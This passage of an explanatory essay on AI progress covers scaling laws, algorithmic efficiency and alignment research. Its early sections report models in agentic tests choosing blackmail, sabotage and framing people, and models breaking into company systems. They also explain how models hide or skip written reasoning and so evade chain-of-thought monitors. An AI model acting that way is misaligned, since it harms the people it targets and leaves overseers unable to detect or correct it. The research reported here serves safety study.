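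Even a perfect test of behaviour would miss part of the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything but may be less safe, because it could help someone design a weapon. As models become more capable, safety training has to improve just to keep the danger constant.

However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than capability gains alone would predict.

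### How far alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues give a detailed example of such training. In their tests, a model acting as an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, says that Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across the three tests.

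The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

They then tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with one twenty-eighth of the data. They also improved Claude's behaviour on a broader automated audit, while training on near-copies did not. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite the advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The researchers used Sonnet 4 for this job because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave.

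In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

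This progress came more from good ideas and small datasets than from extra computing power. But Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models become more capable. Anthropic had applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and its models had stopped blackmailing people in the tests. Even so, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

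Pachocki's possible explanation is that a model that starts with broadly aligned thoughts can learn, after enough training on very hard tasks, to bend them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks recent security incidents with another company's model were probably examples of this. He also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of intelligence.

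### Monitoring gets harder as models improve

If developers can't be sure that a model is aligned, they need to catch it when it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explained in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning was fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

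Pachocki now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets models solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

If a model can plan a break-in without writing out the steps, a monitor that reads its reasoning won't see the plan there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. In *Evidence & Trends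 in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

So AI progress made this safety method possible and is now making it less effective. Faster progress would leave less time to find a replacement. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a model's internal activity. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says OpenAI has no promising backup plan yet. Competition makes the problem worse because some design changes improve a model's unwritten reasoning, and a company that rejects them may fall behind one that accepts them.

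### How much time would be enough?

Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

Optimists have some evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that pretraining on human writing gives models a good grasp of human values, and that gradual progress has let researchers fail, learn and try again. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

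Leike's point is the best reason to think some safety research needs models that don't exist yet. Researchers can't fully test whether they can control a superhuman AI until they have one, and by then a failed test could be catastrophic. In the meantime, they can practise by having weaker models supervise stronger ones, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, and a slower schedule would give them more time to do this.

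## How much of AI progress comes from scale?

Hao thinks better algorithms could have replaced much of the computing power that AI companies bought. How plausible that is depends on how much of the progress so far came from scale. Scale probably accounts for most of the progress in the best models up to early 2025. The evidence for 2026 is harder to interpret, because OpenAI has published how well its newer models predict text but not how much computing power it used to train them.

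### What a scaling law predicts

A language model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it, and the pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives "stove" a 10% chance and the next word is "stove", its loss on that word is 2.30. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero.

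In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is a floor that even a perfect model couldn't go below, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

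Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained to test it. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but much less training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two cost about the same to train. The formula gives these losses, after rounding:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss |
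|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also beat Gopher on most benchmarks. The improvement came from a better balance between model size and training data, so even the research behind the best-known scaling law made training more efficient.

Now suppose a developer gets ten times as much compute. By this formula, the best use of it is a model 2.8 times as large with 3.5 times as much text. Each of the two terms then falls to about 70% of its old value, since 2.8^−0.34 and 3.5^−0.28 are both about 0.70. In general, the loss above the floor is proportional to

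compute^(−αβ/(α+β)) = compute^(−0.154).

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss above the floor by about 30%, and halving that part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute. The returns also diminish. Starting from Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, the first tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.07 and the next by 0.05.

These numbers are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You tried to reproduce the original Chinchilla fit and found that the published formula matched the Chinchilla team's data poorly. Their corrected exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37. With those, ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 34%, and halving that loss takes roughly 50 times the compute instead of 90.

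A small fall in loss can hide a large gain in ability. Suppose that in a proof of 1,000 tokens, only ten depend on getting a difficult step right. If a model's probability of predicting each of those ten correctly rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by just 0.02, but it can now do the proof. Scaling laws predict a fall in loss like this fairly well, but not which abilities will come with it.

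### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, made the classic case for scale in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten everything else by a large margin. Chess researchers had tried to program in what strong players know, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of moves. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in human knowledge helped at first and satisfied researchers, but progress then levelled off while computing kept getting cheaper.

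Sutton's essay urges researchers to work on search and learning because these methods keep improving with more compute. People often cite it as a reason to buy more chips instead of looking for new methods, but somebody has to invent good versions of search and learning. The transformer is arguably one. Sutton isn't sure that language models follow his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use huge amounts of compute but also depend on a lot of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

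The lesson also relied on computing becoming cheaper by itself, but AI companies didn't wait for that. If the price of computing halves every two years, it takes about 25 years to fall 5,000-fold. By one estimate, developers of leading models increased their training compute 5,000-fold in less than two years, mostly by spending more money.

### Evidence from 809 models

That estimate comes from three researchers at MIT, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They wanted to know whether the best developers had better methods or just more compute. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared each one's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. They adjusted the scores so that pure guessing earns zero, then fitted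 this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)). Using it accounts for a model scoring 90% having less room to improve than one scoring 50%. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute would typically raise a model's score from 30% to 49%, or from 80% to 90%.

The period effect measures how much models improved at the same level of compute, as good methods spread through the field. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The remainder covers what is specific to one model, such as how its developer fine-tuned it.

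To see what drove progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, while estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Their equation divides the rise like this:

| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
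| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The last effect is negative because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models did, while Llama 2's efficiency compared better with that of Meta's other models. The headline figure of 80–90% comes from a related calculation that breaks down each model's performance rather than the difference between the two. By that measure, compute explained 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

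By a rough estimate from the same numbers, better methods alone would have raised the score from 30% to about 54%, well short of 85%. This estimate holds compute at Llama 2's level and includes the gains from both shared methods and the developer's advantage.

### Efficiency below the frontier

Scale explains much less about ordinary models. Across all 809 models, differences in compute account for only 32% of the variation in performance, and 47% is particular to individual models. Among models from the same developer and period, after adjusting for compute, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. This gap suggests that developers could still have become much more efficient.

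The researchers estimate that shared algorithmic progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. At the same compute, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than those from the first. A tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 0.79, so a gain of 0.69 is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Compared with small developers' methods, Microsoft's had the same effect as increasing compute by a factor of about 61, while the factor for DeepSeek's was only 2.3.

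Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. This is the study's best evidence for Hao's view that efficiency can replace chips. But the 50-fold figure, which compares Google's Flan UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, leaves out the compute used to train the larger model Minitron was made from. Nvidia cut down a model with 15 billion parameters and retrained what was left on 94 billion tokens. The study's figure for Minitron, about 10^21.4 operations, matches the retraining alone. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens would have taken about 300 times as much compute as the retraining and several times as much as Flan UL2.

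So Minitron took little compute to train partly because a bigger model had already been trained. Any small model that learns from a large one's answers benefits in the same way. The developer effect includes that benefit, but the small model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

### How far to trust the 80–90% figure

The study relies mainly on one benchmark, but the pattern was similar on a set of difficult mathematics problems. On those problems, shared progress contributed a factor of 11, and compute explained about three-quarters of performance at the frontier.

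The 5,000-fold figure is less certain. OpenAI has never said how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, so the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs known in 2025, at only about 5 × 10^26. If GPT-4.5 had used that amount, compute would have grown about 600-fold since Llama 2, which by the study's equation would still account for nearly 90% of the improvement. The researchers also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from the same source as GPT-4.5's, and compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

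Llama 2 wasn't at the frontier in 2023, either. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better model, four months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25 times as much compute. Compute at the frontier therefore grew much less than the study suggests, and the improvement to be explained was also much smaller.

The estimate of shared progress depends heavily on which models the researchers include. For major developers' models alone, the coefficients imply a gain of only about 2.2 times, with enough uncertainty that there may have been no gain. This uncertainty matters for Hao's argument because the major developers make the frontier models.

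The study also can't fully separate the effect of compute from that of what companies buy along with it. A company that doubles its chips probably also hires more researchers and collects better data. The developer effect removes advantages that stay constant, but if a company's data improves as its models grow, the equation attributes part of the gain from better data to compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with various combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. They think the second figure understates the value of research on model design, whose main benefit was making very large training runs possible. When a run spreads over thousands of chips, calculations can become unstable and memory can run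 out. Solving those problems let engineers use far more compute, but a study like the one from MIT counts the result as a gain from scale.

Finally, the researchers excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data didn't cover the compute these models use while answering. When the researchers included these models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest cause. By 2026, nearly all leading models were reasoning models, so the 80–90% figure describes an earlier period.

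### Why many researchers thought scaling was running out

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was OpenAI's largest model and very expensive to run, and the company stopped offering it to outside developers that July. Meta postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model. When GPT-5 came out in August, it disappointed many people who expected an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

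Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5's reception is weak evidence of what a bigger run would have achieved.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold that view and still expect every tenfold increase in compute to produce much better models, if they think AGI also needs a new idea.

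Ilya Sutskever was the most surprising doubter, since he had done as much as anyone to convince OpenAI to scale. In a talk in December 2024, he called data the fossil fuel of AI. Companies can build more chips, but there is only one internet. Under the Chinchilla formula, even a model of unlimited size would have a loss about 0.08 above the floor if it were trained on only 15 trillion tokens, and more chips couldn't reduce it.

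In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that the "age of scaling" lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an "age of research", though with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. In his view, models generalise far worse than people do, which is why they can pass difficult exams but, when asked to fix one bug, bring back an earlier one they had just removed. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with far fewer chips than OpenAI, so he has reason to hope that ideas matter more than scale.

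Sara Hooker, who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, argues instead in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relation between compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, because small models keep outperforming much larger ones released a year or two earlier. Companies can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, training it on a stronger model's answers, or giving it more computing time before it answers. Hooker argues that scaling laws predict loss well but often fail to predict performance on real tasks.

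Hooker has compared Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, with Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that it outperforms. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 on over four times as much text, so training it took about a fifth of the compute used for Falcon. The efficiency gain is impressive but much smaller than the difference in size suggests.

The paper *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026) disputes the common view that AI abilities are growing exponentially. It instead fits an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, and attributes the recent steep rise to adding reasoning to existing language models. The paper acknowledges that data alone generally can't rule out either shape, so its case for levelling off depends on its theory of how reasoning adds to what a model could already do.

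### What happened to pretraining in 2026

Pretraining improved faster in 2026 than it had for years. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to help companies agree on limits to the pace of AI progress. He treats falling loss as a good sign of progress because he thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text.

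The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen part of OpenAI's code. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model or level | Loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
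| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These losses are well below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 because the floor depends on the kind of text, and code is more repetitive than ordinary writing.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, a loss of 0.76 would fall to OpenAI's next range in about half a year. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

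The decline was uneven during the slow period before 2026. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.07 over three years, less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. On his blog, Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's pretraining then barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

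The people who saw a slowdown in pretraining at OpenAI were therefore right about 2024 and 2025, but wrong if they thought it was permanent. GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat period, with about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. It was OpenAI's biggest training run, and it lowered the loss roughly as a scaling law would predict. It didn't look like a success because it was too expensive and not enough of an improvement at the things people wanted.

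OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new method cuts the same code into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00. Without a correction, this would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. Tokenization couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

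### Was OpenAI catching up?

On LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, a simpler explanation than a new era of fast progress. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and its date matches the bend in METR's graph. By then, OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier runs had used, so it could apply the accumulated research and increase the size of its runs several times in quick succession.

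The timing fits this account, since gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the later model GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim the account is definitely true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

Anthropic's data give gw some support. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, so Anthropic had no backlog of delayed gains to produce a large jump. But if Anthropic's loss did start falling faster, OpenAI's failed runs can't explain that. The two companies tested their models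 on different text, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

If both gw and nostalgebraist are right, each company spent part of this period catching up with the other, Anthropic in reinforcement learning and OpenAI in pretraining. Each acceleration would then look larger in one company's data than it was across the field.

### Why faster progress doesn't show that scale caused it

Steady scaling should make loss fall more slowly over time. Under the Chinchilla formula, if compute grows tenfold a year and the loss starts 0.40 above the floor, the gap shrinks to about 0.28 after one year and 0.20 after two, so the yearly improvement drops from 0.12 to 0.08. The decline can speed up only if a company increases its compute faster than before, finds better methods or data, or recovers gains it missed earlier. According to gw, OpenAI did all three.

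There is some evidence that better methods have contributed to AI progress. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (Don't Worry About the Vase). METR's investigators at Anthropic were also confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused that company's acceleration. Scale could still be responsible for much of Anthropic's total progress. For example, extra compute could add ten points a year both before and after a speed-up, which would make up a good part of the total without causing the speed-up.

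The choice of training data could matter too. Raschka expects some future gains from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so training on more code could lower that loss without extra compute and without making the model better at predicting other text.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what has improved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability, while the reasoning model o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

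Some of that progress came from another kind of scale. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But within the same few months, companies did more reinforcement learning, used more compute on each answer and trained models to write out their reasoning. Two of those changes use more compute, but researchers first had to find a training method that made the extra compute useful.

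The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster without a matching change in the main capability indexes. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that makes good use of 10,000 tokens of reasoning can score higher than one that has a lower loss but uses those tokens less well. METR presented this as a hypothesis, but if it's correct, neither loss nor benchmark scores alone can measure how much a company gained from scaling.

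It is hard to tell from the loss curve how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. Suppose the loss on OpenAI's code can't fall below 0.50 and the original Chinchilla exponents apply. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would then take the equivalent of roughly 19 times as much compute. OpenAI could have used 19 times as many operations, made its methods 19 times as efficient, or improved both by a factor of about 4.4. The estimate of 19 also depends heavily on the assumed floor. It would be about 6 with a floor of 0.30 and about 74 with a floor of 0.60.

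Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models fell on the same line as the older ones, extra compute would be enough to explain their lower loss. If they fell well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or better data.

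## How much comes from better algorithms, and do they depend on scale?

Researchers measure a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to match an old method's performance. If the old method takes 10^21 operations to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 2 × 10^20, the gain is 5.

Researchers can measure the gain directly by training models with both methods and comparing them. They can also estimate it from models that companies have already trained, by working out how much of the improvement came from extra compute and counting the rest as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists estimate productivity growth in the same way. This approach works for models that are too expensive to retrain, but what it counts as algorithmic progress also includes better training data, mistakes in the compute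 estimates and anything else the calculation leaves out.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of the remainder comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They took the Chinchilla formula and assumed that every parameter and every token became more productive at a steady rate:

loss = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

Here q_N and q_D start at 1 and grow by a fixed percentage each year. If q_D grows by 50% a year, training on a trillion tokens is as effective as training on 1.5 trillion would have been the year before. Fitting this formula to hundreds of language models suggested that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Developers increased training compute about ten million-fold over roughly the same period, so even by this estimate compute contributed more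 than better methods.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. It also can't easily separate the effect of methods from that of scale, because the best methods and the largest models tended to arrive together. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this could distort the result. A company with unusually good methods might use less data because it can beat its rivals anyway. Fitted to models that do well on little data, the formula would underestimate how much data matters and attribute too much of the field's improvement to the passage of time.

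There is some sign of this. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, but the 2024 study's fit put it at about 0.04. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the estimated rate is about nine times too high. Applying this correction to the whole estimate would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. That must be too low, because the switch to the Transformer alone has given a larger gain in direct tests.

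The bias could also run the other way, because companies with the most data often have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be measured as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which tendency was stronger. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

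### Taking a modern model apart

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the compute themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, a procedure called ablation. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version achieved.

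| Component | Older or simpler version | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Applied after each step instead of before | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the words | Fixed wave patterns | 1.44 times |
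| Activation function, applied inside each layer | GeLU instead of SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design to an early Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement. The team measured only a 7.9-fold improvement when it compared the complete modern model with an LSTM. For the changes made since the first Transformers, the predicted improvement was 3.55-fold and the measured improvement was 1.33-fold.

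Gundlach and colleagues offer an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers probably exaggerates the total in the same way.

Even with generous allowances for improvements the team couldn't test, the total gain at this small scale was about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times that.

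### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The team's explanation is that some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, save a larger fraction of the compute in larger training runs. To look for one, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly.

At the easy threshold, a loss of 5.3, the Transformer's gain was 7.9 times. At a harder one, a loss of 4.4, it was 29 times. The fitted lines show why:

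Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

The floor is 1.9 for both. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times as large with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. At the scale of leading models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the lines give an advantage of about 77 times.

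By contrast, most of the later changes gave a roughly constant advantage as models grew. A modern Transformer improved with size at nearly the same rate as one with four components from around 2017.

The second scale-dependent change was a better way to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Given ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as large but uses only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla formula makes the model 2.8 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much text. The choice between the two rules hardly matters below about 10^20 operations, but by 10^22 the older rule wastes most of the compute. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models that Kaplan's team had tested.

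### How two changes make up 88% of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the compute that notable models used in 2023. Their reconstruction gives a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012.

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
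| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares use a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300 times, and the rest raises it to 3,360 times. "Everything else" consists of the small component changes and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The figure for mixture-of-experts, a constant twofold gain, comes from other researchers.

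If this is right, much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from a few inventions becoming more valuable as developers scaled up, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. A developer could have adopted the Transformer in 2017, made no other algorithmic changes, and still appeared to make rapid algorithmic progress every year by training larger models. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as their compute grows, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

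### Who received the gains

The developers who scaled the most also gained the most from better algorithms. This supports Pachocki's claim that algorithmic progress goes along with access to compute, though it isn't evidence about who discovered the algorithms. It also weakens Hao's suggestion that better algorithms could have replaced chips, since the most valuable algorithms gave smaller gains to anyone with fewer chips.

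The 22,000-fold figure overstates algorithmic progress for small developers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the Gundlach team's figures to compare a developer that kept scaling from 2017 to 2025 with one that stayed at 10^18 operations. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the developer that kept scaling and about every 13 months for the one that didn't. Most of the smaller developer's gain came from the Transformer.

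For training runs of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better algorithms is perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware they would expect over a decade. But a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second finishes such a run in 25 seconds. No company that sells a language model works at that scale, so we can learn little from the comparison about a start-up or a university with a few hundred chips.

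Developers with modest budgets may also catch up with the frontier in the long run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models this and concludes that they eventually will, even if some improvements depend on scale, as long as some new methods keep spreading through the field. Catching up could take much longer if leading companies keep their best methods secret.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

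The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters. Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, has about 2,400 times as many. The final experiments took three days on eight chips. The 2023 figure requires extrapolating the LSTM line to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

A small error in the slopes therefore has a large effect. When the team made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. In an earlier version of the paper, the total for 2012 to 2023 was 6,930 times, about double the current figure. But in every variation of the slopes the team tried, two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

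The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published little about how to scale LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap, just as they allowed plain gradient descent to train Transformers almost as well as the usual optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues used a well-regarded LSTM recipe and tuned how fast each type of model learned, but they couldn't search every setting at every size.

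Mixture-of-experts could push the result the other way. Forethought cites two estimates of its gain, about 7 times at 10^22 operations and 20 times at 10^20, with the gain growing with scale. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above the constant gain of 2 times used in the reconstruction. If either is roughly right, scale-dependent methods account for more than 88%.

### Data and reinforcement learning

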